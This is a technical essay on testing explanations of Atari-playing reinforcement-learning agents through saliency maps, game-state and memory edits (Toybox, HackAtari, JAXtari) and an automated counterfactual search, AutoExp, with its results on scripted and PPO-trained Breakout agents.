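A saliency map is a heat map over a game frame that marks the pixels that most influence the agent. One method blurs a small patch of the frame and measures how much the network's output changes. People readily interpret the bright areas as what the agent is "looking at" and use them to explain its behaviour. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) identified 46 claims about agents, in 11 papers, that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

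Atrey and colleagues used Toybox to test three such explanations. In Breakout, the map was bright around a tunnel, as if the agent were aiming there. They moved the whole wall sideways, including the tunnel. If the tunnel itself mattered, the bright patch should have moved with it and stayed about as bright. Instead, it faded when the wall moved left and grew brighter when the wall moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well didn't restore the original pattern. This experiment measured the map rather than the agent's aim, but its result agrees with that of the Toybox tunnel test, which measured the hits directly.

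In Amidar, the saliency map often showed the displayed score as brightly as the player's character. The experimenters tried intermittently resetting the score to zero, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, and starting it at 3,000 and counting down. They averaged the results over 50 runs of 1,000 steps each. All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected, typically because it died early, yet the brightness of the score stayed close to normal. The map correctly marked the score as relevant to the agent's play, even though a human player would ignore it, but the score's brightness gave almost no indication of how much each change would hurt the agent.

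The third explanation was that enemies become brighter as they approach because the agent has learned to avoid them. Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies nearer and farther and found no significant effect on brightness, but this does not rule out an effect. In recorded play, one enemy's brightness fell slightly with distance (a slope of −0.008), and this trend was very unlikely to be chance. When they moved the enemy, the slope was slightly steeper, at −0.011, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

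Making a saliency map is an intervention on the pixels. Blurring a patch can create an image the game would never draw, and the network's response to it may mean little. Editing the state avoids this problem because the game draws the new image. A state edit can still change more than the experimenter intended, which Atrey and colleagues call a "fat-hand" intervention. For example, moving the player in Amidar also changes its distance from every enemy.

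### Editing the original games

Toybox offers only three games. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) instead edits the memory of the original games while they run on the emulator. It uses OCAtari, an earlier tool from the same group, to identify which memory cells hold each object's position, colour and other properties, and then overwrites those cells. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, setting cells 77 to 86 to zero turns all the cars black. This approach doesn't require rebuilding the game, so it works on agents that other people have already trained.

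Their Pong experiment shows most clearly what such edits can reveal. The computer opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so a trained agent can do well by watching either one. Saliency maps highlight the ball and both paddles, so they don't show which one the agent relies on. The researchers made the opponent stand still after returning the ball. A person would barely notice, but the trained agent went from winning easily to losing badly.

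Here are the average scores for that experiment and four others. The agents all learned by PPO, a common training algorithm.

| Game and edit | Agent, original game | Same agent, edited game | Agent trained on the edited game | People, original game | People, edited game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Freeway, cars all one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
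| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Boxing, one arm only | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 | 50,000 |

The agents trained on the edited games are an important control. In Pong, such an agent scored 18.1, so the edited game isn't too hard, and the original agent's collapse was due to what it had learned. In Donkey Kong, even an agent trained without barrels scored nothing. Delfosse and colleagues explain that the agents never learned to reach the end of the level because they had never seen a reward for it. The fall from 3,480 to 0 therefore shows a gap in the original agent's abilities, but doesn't show that it relied on a misleading cue. The human scores are only a rough guide, since each may be an average over as few as three people.

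By 2025, HackAtari had grown from 50 variations on 16 games to more than 224 on 33. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of agent on about 30 of these variations, covering 17 games. They mostly chose edits that should make a game easier, such as stopping all the cars in Freeway, so that greater difficulty couldn't explain a lower score. They also had 128 people practise one game each and then play the original and an edited version. They report that people coped with the simpler games, while every type of agent did significantly worse on the edited games overall.

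The agents differed, however. One that works with a list of objects instead of raw pixels lost only about 20% of its score, and another, with a more complex network, still averaged above human level on the edited games. Blüml and colleagues conclude that agents consistently rely on shortcuts. The Pong result supports this well because the edit separates two specific cues. A lower score in a game with many changes at once shows that some part of the edit mattered, but not which part.

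The most recent work again uses rebuilt games. *JAXtari* (2026) describes Atari-style games rewritten in JAX, a system for fast numerical computing, so that many copies can run in parallel on graphics processors. Experimenters can change a game's rules, physics or appearance in its source code instead of searching for memory cells. As with Toybox, experimenters using an agent trained elsewhere will first have to check that it can play the new version.

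### Can an impossible state explain normal behaviour?

Many of these edits create situations that would never arise in play. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) sorts states by how an agent could get into them. The agent reaches *on-policy* states through its normal behaviour. It could reach *off-policy* states by playing differently, but doesn't. No way of playing leads to *unreachable* states. Tosch uses *concept space* for the set of all meaningful states, including unreachable ones. This set includes a Breakout board that starts with a single brick missing from the middle of the wall, but not a screen of random dots.

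Witty and colleagues tested agents in an editable version of Amidar. In one case, they marked a single line of the maze as covered before play began. This left the agent less to do, but it collected only about a tenth of its usual reward. When they marked one to four lines this way, or started the player somewhere new, the agent mostly stood still and often died without covering any lines. Other agents, trained on these altered boards, reached 77% and 90% of the normal score, so the boards were playable.

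The agent may stand still on these boards because they are unfamiliar, rather than because it normally relies on a particular arrangement of lines. It never had to learn a sensible response to them, and a network may do almost anything with unfamiliar input. Witty and colleagues found that the agent did worst in states whose representations in the network's last layer were furthest from those of its training states. Making the game easier doesn't rule out this explanation, since a board that is easier for a person can be just as unfamiliar to the network.

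On the other hand, Pong supports Tosch's conjecture that experimenters can identify some effects only in states that no agent would reach. The opponent is programmed to follow the ball, so the game will never separate the two cues as the edit does, no matter how the agent plays. Witty and colleagues add a practical reason for using unreachable states. An evaluator may not know what the agent saw in training, but an unreachable state is certain to be new to it. That matters for predicting how an agent will cope with novelty, which is a different aim from explaining its past behavior.

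Changing the environment reveals more about an agent if the agent still acts competently afterwards, because a collapse in its behaviour fits almost any theory of what it normally does. In DeepMind's sand-and-grass maze, one agent trained only with the floor type linked to the reward's position. When the experimenters broke that link, the agent still walked to one end as competently as before, and the floor determined which way it turned in about 99% of runs. When they placed the reward on the left regardless of the floor, it went left only 54% of the time. It is hard to see why an agent would follow the floor so consistently in an unfamiliar maze unless it had been following the floor all along.

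Naming a specific alternative gives some protection, because a frozen paddle doesn't count as moving right. But this doesn't help if the alternative is "stays still", and it can't show that the agent moved right for its usual reasons.

Experimenters can also limit themselves to states the game can reach, which answers part of the objection. Witty and colleagues let a person or another agent play for a while before the tested agent took over, or made the tested agent take 10 or 20 random actions. But the resulting states differ from the agent's normal play in many values at once, so the experimenter can't tell which one mattered without editing them separately.

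## Choosing what to change

Toybox stores a Breakout state as a nested text file. The game contains bricks, each brick has a position, and each position consists of two numbers. An atomic variable, the smallest thing an experimenter can change, is a single value at the bottom of this structure, such as the paddle's horizontal position.

About nine in ten of these values describe bricks. Tosch's results include at least thirteen for each brick: two for position, two for size, four for colour, and one each for row, column, depth, points and whether the brick is still there. The 108 bricks therefore have about 1,400 values, most of which probably don't affect what an agent does. AutoExp picks variables at random from the whole list, so it will spend most of its time editing bricks unless someone shortens the list.

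Tosch wanted users to choose explicitly which values, if any, to leave out, so that other researchers could repeat the search. In one run she kept eleven stored values and added three quantities of her own. She left out the positions of the ball and paddle, which the tests for aiming already use.

Pruning the list of things to change saves time, but it relies on the experimenter's idea of what could matter. Most people would have pruned the displayed score in Amidar, but changing it affected how well the agent played.

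### Concepts the game does not store

People explain what happens in Breakout by saying that the ball was too far away or that few bricks were left, but a program may not store the distance to the ball or the number of bricks.

Suppose an experimenter suspects that an agent plays differently when fewer bricks remain. If the game stores no count, the experimenter can lower it only by deleting bricks, and must choose which ones. If removing any six bricks has the same effect, the count is a sensible variable. If removing six from one column changes the behaviour but removing six scattered ones does not, the agent is responding to something other than the count. Tosch hoped that different ways of producing a given count would usually be equivalent, and concluded that the count is the wrong variable when they aren't.

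Reporting the raw edits would be accurate but not very useful, since few readers will recognise "the top row turned red" in a list of 54 numbers. AutoExp therefore lets the user define composite variables, each built from several atomic ones. Tosch divides them into two types by whether the order of the edits matters.

The colour of the top row is a type 1 composite. The row has 18 bricks, and each stores separate numbers for red, green and blue. To turn the row red, the program sets every red value to a high number and every green and blue value to zero. The order of these changes doesn't affect the final state.

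The horizontal distance between ball and paddle is type 2, because the program must set one position before it can work out the other. To set a distance of 30, Tosch's code does the following:

1. It chooses at random whether to place the ball or the paddle first. Say it chooses the paddle.
2. It draws a position for the paddle, say 90.
3. It adds or subtracts the distance, again at random, which puts the ball at 120 or at 60.

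If the ball had gone first, the same request would have produced a different state. The printed code also doesn't check the result. With the paddle at 20, subtracting 30 would put the ball at −10, outside the wall.

This variable has two further problems. The code draws new positions for both objects, so a change in distance from 20 to 30 may also carry the ball across the screen, and the experimenter can't tell which change the agent responded to. Keeping the ball where it was and moving only the paddle would be cleaner. The distance also has no direction, which matters for StayAlive:

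| Ball *x* | Paddle *x* | Distance | Ball *x* minus paddle *x* | StayAlive's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 120 | 20 | −20 | left |
| 90 | 120 | 30 | −30 | left |
| 150 | 120 | 30 | 30 | right |
| 60 | 80 | 20 | −20 | left |

The agent can make either move at a distance of 30. A search might report that increasing the distance from 20 to 30 made the agent go right, when the actual cause was that the ball had landed on the other side. The signed difference predicts the move correctly in every row. The last row tests this further by moving both objects by the same amount, which leaves the difference unchanged. If the agent's move had changed there, it would have to depend on something besides the difference. Atrey and colleagues call an edit "semantics-preserving" if it changes the state but keeps the concept of interest intact.

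### Reading, setting and sampling

Each variable in AutoExp has three operations. Reading computes the variable's current value from the state. Setting changes the state so that the variable takes a requested value. Sampling chooses which value to request. Reading and setting are trivial for an atomic variable. For the distance, reading is a subtraction, setting is the procedure above, and sampling is the step that chose the value 30.

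Separating these tasks lets an experimenter try a different range of distances without changing the code that places the ball. It also lets them build composites from other composites. For example, Tosch defines the straight-line distance between ball and paddle from the horizontal and vertical distances.

An experimenter can test a composite by setting it and reading it back. The code for straight-line distance printed in Tosch's dissertation appears to fail this test. The reading code combines the horizontal and vertical distances by Pythagoras's theorem, but the setting code sets only two coordinates, placing them the full requested distance apart. If the ball is 30 to the side and the requested distance is 50, the vertical distance should be 40, but the code would make it 50, and reading the composite back would give about 58. The printed version may be abridged, but such mistakes are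 easy to make and don't crash the game.

### Where new values come from

AutoExp bases its new values on recorded play. The experimenter has one or more agents play the game, and the program estimates how common each value of each variable is. By default it uses kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve over every recorded value and averages the curves:

p(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ *K*(*x* − *x*ᵢ)

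Here *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the recorded values and *K* is the bell curve. Drawing from p(*x*) means picking a recorded value at random and adding a little noise. This works for a position on the screen but not for the wall of bricks, which is encoded as one number. For the wall, the user has to write a sampler that treats each brick separately.

If repeated draws all return a variable's current value, AutoExp treats the variable as a constant and drops it. The recordings therefore limit what the search can find. A user who suspects that a variable matters, even though it never changes in the recordings, has to supply other data or write a sampler.

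A bigger difficulty is that p(*x*) describes each variable on its own. Tosch's definition of an explanation calls for P(*X* | rest), the distribution of the variable given everything else in the state. Take StayAlive with the ball at 100 and the paddle at 120, and suppose the recordings contain these (invented) frequencies:

| New paddle position | Share of all frames | Share of frames with the ball at 100 | Does StayAlive now move right? |
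|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30% | 1% | yes |
| 90 | 10% | 30% | yes |

Either position explains why the agent moved left rather than right. AutoExp is three times as likely to try 20, although in normal play the paddle is almost never there when the ball is at 100. This is harmless for StayAlive, because its rule is the same at any distance. But a trained network might respond to a paddle that far away in a way that reveals little about its usual play.

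Tosch acknowledged the mismatch and left the experimenter to choose recordings that resemble the state being edited. She expected the system to work fairly well anyway, since it was never guaranteed to find every explanation.

Statisticians face the same problem when they measure a variable's importance by shuffling its values and seeing how much a model's predictions worsen. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) gives simple examples in which shuffling one variable independently of the others produces misleading results, because the model must predict far from its training data. Drawing realistic values instead generally requires a second model of how that variable depends on the others. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) proposes several restricted ways of shuffling and reports that they are much better at identifying the variables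 that matter.

Some work on agents also uses conditional distributions. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) and *ReShap* (2026) divide the credit for a decision among the variables in the state. A variable's Shapley value is the average amount that revealing it adds to the prediction, over all the orders in which the variables could be revealed. ReShap fills in the unrevealed variables according to how often the agent's policy reaches each state.

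But conditional draws bring back the problem that experiments were supposed to solve. Imagine a simplified Pong in which the ball and the opponent's paddle are always both high or both low, each half the time. The agent moves up exactly when the opponent's paddle is high, and ignores the ball. In a frame where both are high:

| What is known | Chance of moving up, conditional draws | Chance of moving up, independent draws |
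|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ball is high | 1 | 0.5 |
| opponent's paddle is high | 1 | 1 |
| both are high | 1 | 1 |
| **Credit to the ball** | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Credit to the opponent's paddle** | 0.25 | 0.5 |

With conditional draws, the ball gets half the credit because it indicates where the paddle is. Independent draws produce frames the game would never show, and those frames distinguish the ball's effect from the paddle's. Conditional draws are also hard to make in practice, because a recording will contain hardly any frames that match the current state on all the other 1,500 values.

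So conditional sampling helps to produce plausible states, but it is a poor way to separate variables that move together. Tosch's definition asks for it, while her own conjecture about unreachable states points the other way. Drawing each variable independently seems a reasonable default for a search, so long as someone looks at the states it produces. (Models that generate whole states are another option, with problems of their own.)

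### One change or several

AutoExp changes either one atomic variable at a time or the group of variables that makes up one composite, so any change in behaviour can be attributed to a single edit. However, some behaviours change only when two things change together.

Tosch's example is making StayAlive miss the ball. (Hit or miss is not a valid outcome pair for this agent, but the case is easy to follow.) The ball has to be both far to the side and low, so that the paddle can't get there in time. Suppose the ball falls straight down at 3 positions per frame and the paddle moves at 2:

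| Ball's height above the paddle | Sideways gap to the paddle's edge | Frames until the ball arrives | Frames the paddle needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 4 | 50 | 2 | hit |
| 150 | 60 | 50 | 30 | hit |
| 30 | 4 | 10 | 2 | hit |
| 30 | 60 | 10 | 30 | miss |

In the first row, neither change alone causes a miss, so an experimenter who tried them separately would conclude that height and distance are both irrelevant. Tosch thought single changes were exceedingly unlikely to cause a miss, but that depends on when the experimenter intervenes. In the third row, where the ball is already low, moving the paddle far away is enough to cause one. Even so, when Tosch searched for changes that would make a jittery variant of StayAlive miss, all thirty searches ran for twelve hours without finding any.

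Target, the most elaborate of her scripted agents, poses a similar problem. It aims at the non-empty column with the fewest bricks, choosing the first if there is a tie. If one column has two bricks and the others have five or six, removing any single brick doesn't change its aim. Removing both bricks from the short column does. With a composite for "number of bricks in this column", the experimenter could empty the column in a single change. A good composite thus lets the experimenter change several values together, but she has to guess in advance which values belong together.

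The usual way to study combinations is a factorial experiment, which tries every combination of the chosen settings, as in the table for StayAlive. Factorial designs also save effort in field trials because every run helps to estimate the effect of every variable, which is a large advantage when results are noisy. With fixed seeds there is no noise to average out, so the main reason to use a factorial design here is to find combinations that matter. Tosch wanted AutoExp to run such experiments and described three obstacles.

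### Overlapping variables and vanishing edits

The first obstacle is that composite variables overlap with the variables they are made from. If an experimenter sets the paddle to 50 and also changes the distance between ball and paddle, setting the distance may move the paddle again, so the later edit overrides the earlier one. The experimenter can avoid this by never changing a composite together with its own parts, but this leaves some combinations untested.

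Second, the environment's rules may overwrite an edit, as when an Amidar enemy jumps back to its place in the lookup table. In Tosch's example, a game computes the ball's direction and speed from its horizontal velocity, so it undoes any edit to the direction at the next step. Delfosse and colleagues found that the original Pong stores the opponent's paddle position in two memory cells, 21 and 50. Editing cell 21 moves the paddle, but the game ignores a new value in cell 50 and overwrites it one step later.

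Tosch proposes that the program count the atomic variables that differ between the original and edited states, advance both states by one step with the same action and seeds, and count again. If fewer variables differ, the step has undone at least part of the edit, and the program should raise an error. If more differ, the edit has affected other variables, and the program should give a warning.

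| Edit | Differences at first | Differences one step later | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle moved | 1 | 1 | none |
| Amidar enemy moved off its fixed loop | 1 | 0 | error |
| Ball's horizontal velocity changed | 1 | 2 | warning |

The experimenter can then drop the washed-out variable or combine it with the variable that controls it. The warning in the third row is harmless because a ball with a new velocity should end up somewhere else.

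Counting differences can also miss a failed edit. If an edited enemy makes the player lose a life and then jumps back to its unedited position, one difference has vanished and another has appeared, so the total is still 1. It would be safer to check whether the edit itself is still in effect.

She also tentatively suggests that joint experiments could be limited to edits that keep the number of differences constant while the original actions play out. Recolouring bricks would qualify, but moving the ball would qualify only until it hit a different brick. Over a long window, the rule would probably allow little except changes of appearance, which people seldom want to study.

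Later tools get around overwriting by repeating the edit. HackAtari can rewrite memory cells at every step, and *JAXtari* has a class of modifications that act immediately after each step. However, moving an enemy once tests how the agent responds to an enemy in that place, while holding it there tests how the agent plays a game in which that enemy can't move. JAXtari also lets experimenters change things that memory edits couldn't, because the original games never kept them in memory, such as the positions of the ladders in Kangaroo.

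### How many combinations?

The third obstacle is the number of variables. Just switching each of 1,500 values between its old setting and one new one gives 2¹⁵⁰⁰ combinations, a 452-digit number. Designs that test only a carefully chosen fraction of the combinations would still be too large, in Tosch's view. Many of the variables are also continuous and would first have to be divided into a few levels. Finally, factorial designs are good at measuring the size of an effect, while a single AutoExp search only checks whether the alternative occurred.

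Small combinations are more manageable than this makes them sound. At Toybox's speed of 7,200 frames per second, with 50 frames per rerun and leaving out the agent's own computation, the times work out as follows:

| Search | Reruns | Time |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of 1,500 variables, one new value each | 1.1 million | about 2 hours |
| All pairs of 1,500 variables, ten new values each | 112 million | about 9 days |
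| All triples of 1,500 variables, one new value each | 561 million | about 45 days |
| All pairs of 50 variables, ten new values each | 122,500 | about 14 minutes |

An experimenter who first cuts the list to 50 plausible variables can therefore try every pair. Newer environments also save time. JAXtari's benchmark games run at a million or more steps per second on one graphics processor, which would cut nine days to less than two hours. The agent's own computation would then probably take most of the time.

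Researchers who explain classifiers have tried other ways of searching for joint changes. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) describes methods that keep a population of edited inputs, vary them, and favour those that change the classification while altering few features. The user can mark some features as off limits. *Class-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Counterfactual Explanation Generation* (2026) trains a program to build an edit one feature at a time, with a penalty for each feature it alters. Either idea could be applied to agents, but each trial would then need a rollout instead of one quick prediction. A yes-or-no test on a trace also doesn't measure how close a failed edit came to passing.

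Another approach is to start with a large edit that works and undo parts of it until only the necessary changes remain. Software testers shrink failing inputs this way and call it delta debugging. It would suit Tosch's strong explanations, which can include irrelevant changes. The result may still be only one of several sufficient sets of changes.

### Can a program find the concepts?

Some later work reduces manual definition. *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) extracts the labelled objects that HackAtari's edits rely on. An experimenter then has the ball and the paddle, but still needs to define the relation between them.

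*Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) automates the choice among concepts that a person or a language model has already proposed. Each concept is a yes-or-no question about a state, such as whether the paddle is to the right of a certain point. A concept is relevant to decisions if, without it, the agent would confuse states that call for different actions.

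In a small example, an agent moves around a ring of four numbered states and earns a reward in states 1 and 3. The concept "even number" separates the rewarded states from the others, while "divisible by three" groups state 1 with state 2. A policy given only the first concept earns 9.5, and one given only the second earns 9.1. For larger problems, the algorithm selects a limited number of concepts so that the expected future reward of any action differs little between states the concepts don't distinguish.

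That calculation requires estimates of future reward, which an experimenter with a black-box agent may not have, but the same idea works with behaviour. If the agent acts differently in two states where a composite has the same value, the composite has left out something that affects the agent's actions. In StayAlive, the unsigned distance fails this test and the signed difference passes.

A program can read Raman and colleagues' concepts from a state, but it has no procedure for setting them in the environment. *Bridging the Gap* (2020) has the same limitation. Users supply concepts, trained classifiers recognise them, and the program forms combinations such as "not *A*" or "*A* or *B*" without further human work. A classifier can recognise that the ball is "dangerously placed", for example, but it doesn't specify where to put the ball.

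Other researchers change learned concepts inside the agent. *Prism* (2026) took 500 Go positions and replaced the concept the agent had assigned to each one with each of five alternatives in turn. The agent's move changed in 69.4% of the 2,500 trials. *Escaping Local Views* (2026) switched individual concepts on or off in a team of agents and found that some affected the win rate much more than others. These are good tests of whether a concept influences an agent's choices, but they require access to the agent's internals and work on agents designed around such concepts. For a black-box agent, someone still has to write the code that turns a concept into a change in the environment.

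## Running the automated search

AutoExp automates the cycle of edits and reruns, starting from a recorded run that ends in the behaviour someone wants to explain. Tosch tried this prototype on four scripted agents and ten trained ones, and most searches found no explanation.

### The main loop

With Q as the test for the alternative behaviour, the main program works like this:

```
look-back = the fewest steps on which Q can work
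while look-back is less than the length of the recording:
    start = the recorded state that many steps before the end
    clear the list of changes tried
    while some variables remain untried:
        edited = start with one new change
        trace = run the agent from edited for look-back steps
        if Q is true of trace:
            return edited
    look-back = twice look-back, or the length of the
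                recording if that is smaller
```

Take a recording of 64 frames, the length Tosch used, and a test that needs at least three. The program first edits the state three frames before the end, and runs the agent for three frames after each edit. When it has worked through the variables without success, it goes back six frames and begins again with the full list, then 12, 24 and 48. Doubling 48 gives 96, which the program cuts to 64, but the outer loop then stops because 64 is not less than the length of the recording. As printed, it never edits the first recorded state. (Tosch's text also describes the search as starting one step back, rather than at the shortest window the test allows.)

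The loop uses the recording as its baseline instead of rerunning the unedited state. This works if the seeds reproduce the run exactly. If they don't, an edit with no effect can appear to work because the agent made a different random choice in the second run. This seems to have happened in some of the results below.

### Choosing the next change

A second program supplies the edits:

```
for each variable already tried, in order:
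    draw a new value for it
    if the value is usable:
        return the state with that one change
while some variables remain untried:
    pick an untried variable at random
    draw a new value for it
    if the value is usable:
        return the state with that one change
```

A usable value differs from the current one and from those the search has already tried. This is easy to check for whole numbers. Decimals almost never repeat exactly, so without a further rule the program could spend hours on paddle positions of 100.01, 100.02 and so on. AutoExp is meant to reject values very close to earlier ones. Once it has tried a preset number of values, it also sorts them into intervals of width

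*h* = 3.49 σ / *n*^(1/3)

where *n* is the number of values tried and σ is their standard deviation. It then accepts a new value only if it falls in an empty interval. With 27 values and a standard deviation of 30, the intervals are about 35 wide. Values with that spread would typically cover a range of about 120, or three to four intervals, and 27 of them will usually leave no gaps. At that point AutoExp has effectively finished with the variable.

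The printed pseudocode for this step can't exactly match the code Tosch ran. It has no line that accepts a second decimal value before the search reaches the preset number, yet one of her searches tried seven horizontal velocities for the ball.

The order of the search probably matters more. AutoExp returns to variables it has already tried before picking a new one, so it tries nearly every value of one variable before moving to the next. The first variable is usually part of a brick. On average, about 750 of the 1,500 variables will come before the paddle's horizontal position, and each may take several edits. Trying one value of every variable, then a second value of each, would reach the paddle much sooner, although it might take several rounds to find a value that works.

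Tosch considered weighting variables by their nesting depth in the state file, which would have made the search focus less on bricks, but thought this premature because users could shorten the list of variables themselves.

### How far back to go

Suppose an agent hits the ball with the centre of its paddle, and someone wants to know what would have made it miss. One frame before contact, the ball is just above the centre of the paddle, so the agent will hit it whatever action it chooses. In Tosch's view, an edit at that moment could at best reveal something about the ball's path, and nothing about how the agent makes decisions.

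An earlier edit gives the agent time to respond, but it may also give the agent time to undo the effect. Imagine a paddle 16 positions wide that moves 2 positions per frame to get under a ball falling straight down. The experimenter wants the agent to hit the ball with the outer third of the paddle, and shifts the paddle 26 positions to one side. With these invented numbers, the result depends on when the shift happens:

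| Frames before contact | Gap between ball and paddle centre at contact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18 | miss |
| 8 | 10 | miss |
| 10 | 6 | hit with the outer third |
| 16 | 0 | hit with the middle |

A search that looks back 4, 8 and then 16 frames skips the moment when this shift works. It could still succeed at 8 frames with a smaller shift of 22, so trying more shift sizes partly makes up for the gaps between frames. That won't help if the agent decides at one particular moment and the search only checks before and after it.

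Tosch recognised that doubling could miss the critical moment. She suggested picking the look-back at random within each doubled interval, for example anywhere from 9 to 16 frames, so that different searches would cover different moments. Computers that share a network line choose how long to wait before resending a message in a similar way. Doubling covers the recording faster than moving back one frame at a time. Going from 3 to 48 frames takes five passes through the variables instead of 46.

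For agents whose randomness it didn't control, AutoExp also looked for a moment when a single different action would have produced the alternative. This avoids wasted effort when nothing the agent did could have changed the outcome. But one action barely moves the paddle, so the check may also rule out cases where the agent would have had to act differently for several frames in a row.

### Four agents with known rules

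Tosch tested the search on StayAlive and her three other scripted agents, whose rules are known, so wrong answers are easy to spot. The agents range from simple to fairly complicated, so a failure can also show what kind of rule the search handles poorly.

**StayAliveJitter** keeps the paddle under the ball, as StayAlive does, but sometimes moves at random. It chases the ball only when the ball is moving away from the paddle, which removes StayAlive's jerky back-and-forth. The parameter θ sets how random it is. At θ = 0.1, it follows a ball that is moving away about 90% of the time and goes the wrong way 0.5% of the time, because two separate random draws must both come up for a wrong move. When there is nothing to chase, it goes left 5% of the time, right 5% of the time, and otherwise stays still.

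SmarterStayAlive makes no random moves. Its extra sideways shift at the edges of the board is meant to change the angle at which the ball leaves the paddle, so that the ball doesn't keep retracing the same path.

**Target** behaves like StayAliveJitter until it scores. After that, whenever the ball enters a box around the paddle, the agent estimates where the ball will come down and positions the paddle to send it towards the column with the fewest bricks. The estimate ignores bounces off the side walls, and the agent sometimes adds a random move.

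Tosch wrote down what she expected the search to find for each agent. Her least obvious prediction was that a wider paddle might make Target miss. The box around the paddle grows with the paddle's width, so Target would rely on its faulty estimate for longer. A person watching the game probably wouldn't think of this, so it is a good test of an automated search.

Tosch ran thirty searches for each combination of agent and behaviour, with a limit of 12 hours per search. The two agents without random moves barely tested the search. SmarterStayAlive had no valid outcome pairs. For StayAlive, only one movement test gave the program anything to search, and all 19 of those searches timed out. Tosch was content with this because she wanted the tests to produce no result when a behaviour hadn't occurred. But it means that only the two partly random agents test whether AutoExp can find a correct answer.

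### What the searches found for StayAliveJitter

These are the results with the agent's randomness nominally controlled. The alternative to aiming left was aiming right, and the alternative to a miss was a hit. Repeated answers are variables that came up in more than one search for the same behaviour.

| Behaviour | Repeated answers (number of searches) | One-off answers | Timed out | No valid pair | Total |
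|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim left | ball's height (7), paddle *x* (5), ball *x* (2) | 2 | 14 | 0 | 30 |
| Aim right | ball's height (20), paddle *x* (2) | 1 | 7 | 0 | 30 |
| Missed ball | ball's horizontal velocity (2) | 16 | 12 | 0 | 30 |
| Hit ball | none | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Four movement tests together | none | 24 | 1 | 93 | 118 |

The search's most common answer, the ball's height, can't be part of the agent's reasons. Neither StayAliveJitter nor the test for aiming uses it, so the effect, though real, must come from the game. Raising or lowering the ball could make it hit the paddle or a brick at a different time and bounce off in another direction. A ball placed too low might be lost, and the game would then serve a new one from somewhere else.

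All the one-off answers are properties of individual bricks. Of the 16 for missed balls, four are colour changes. If the randomness had really been fixed, recolouring a brick could not have turned a miss into a hit. Most likely, the rerun didn't repeat the agent's original random choices, so the agent might have hit the ball without any edit. Rerunning the unedited state would have shown this.

Tosch also ran the searches without controlling the agent's randomness. For the three behaviours below, most or all of them found no moment when a single different action would have produced the alternative:

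| Behaviour | No single action would do | One-off answers |
|---|---|---|
| Aim left | 28 | 2 |
| Aim right | 21 | 9 |
| Hit ball | 30 | 0 |

The one-off answers were the paddle's speed and ten brick properties. For missed balls, the searches returned the width of brick 104 twice and nine other brick properties once each. Another 19 searches are unaccounted for. The four movement tests produced another 38 one-off brick properties, 16 of them in the test for moving in the opposite direction to the ball.

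Tosch's discussion doesn't match these results. She names the paddle's position as the only promising answer for StayAliveJitter, and only for aiming right, and says no other answer came up more than once. But with randomness controlled, six answers came up more than once, and the ball's height came up ten times as often as the paddle's position for aiming right. With randomness uncontrolled, the paddle's position doesn't appear, and the only repeated answer is the width of brick 104. Her follow-up check covers four searches that found the paddle's position for aiming right, but the results list only two. Perhaps she wrote the discussion about an earlier set of runs. She also says that more than half the searches for moving in the opposite direction gave answers that were probably due to chance, which does fit the uncontrolled results (16 of 30).

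### Target's hidden variables

Target gave the search more chances to find something specific to an agent. With randomness controlled, 81 of its 240 searches timed out and 104 returned an explanation. Forty of those explanations were brick properties, and each appeared only once for a given behaviour.

The ball's height was again the most common answer for aiming, returned by 7 searches for aiming left and 11 for aiming right. Target does use the ball's height, but this result is weak evidence that Target's rule is responsible. Searches on StayAliveJitter, which ignores the ball's height, returned the same answer even more often.

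None of the searches confirmed the prediction about a wider paddle. Of the 30 that looked for a way to make Target miss, 22 timed out and the other 8 had no miss to use as a contrast. The searches also didn't identify the arrangement of bricks as a reason for where Target aims, although the agent uses it to choose a column. The only brick property they identified was a colour.

Tosch gave two reasons for this. Target bases its decisions on quantities it computes internally, such as the edges of the box, so each stored value may have little effect on its own. It also uses these quantities only in particular situations, so an edit made at any other time has no effect. Many trained agents probably have both features.

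### Ten trained agents

The trained agents had learned Breakout by PPO, the training algorithm mentioned earlier. Tosch ran thirty searches on each, using the full list of stored values and none of her composite variables. The combined results were:

| Result | Searches |
|---|---|
| Timed out after 12 hours | 195 |
| Paddle's horizontal position | 15 |
| Ball's horizontal position | 3 |
| Ball's horizontal velocity | 3 |
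| Something that did not recur | 43 |
| Not accounted for | 41 |
| **Total** | **300** |

The timed-out searches ran for 2,340 hours in total. The 41 missing searches might be ones in which the behaviour or its alternative never occurred, as happened with the scripted agents, but Tosch doesn't explain why they are missing. She also pools the results for the ten agents, so the fifteen searches that found the paddle's position could come from many agents or only a few.

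Of the 43 answers that didn't recur, 42 were brick properties and one was the paddle's speed. Chance alone could easily explain why no visual property of a brick came up more than once, a result that surprised Tosch. If 42 searches each picked one of about 1,400 brick values at random, we would expect about 0.6 matches among the 861 pairs of searches, and the probability of no matches would be about 54%. For the same reason, two searches that agree on a brick, as with brick 104, aren't much evidence that the brick matters.

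Fifteen searches agreed on one variable out of 1,500, the paddle's position, so changing it must have had a real effect. The effect could still be on the game or the test rather than on the agent, because moving the paddle changes where the ball lands on it whatever the agent does.

### Narrower searches
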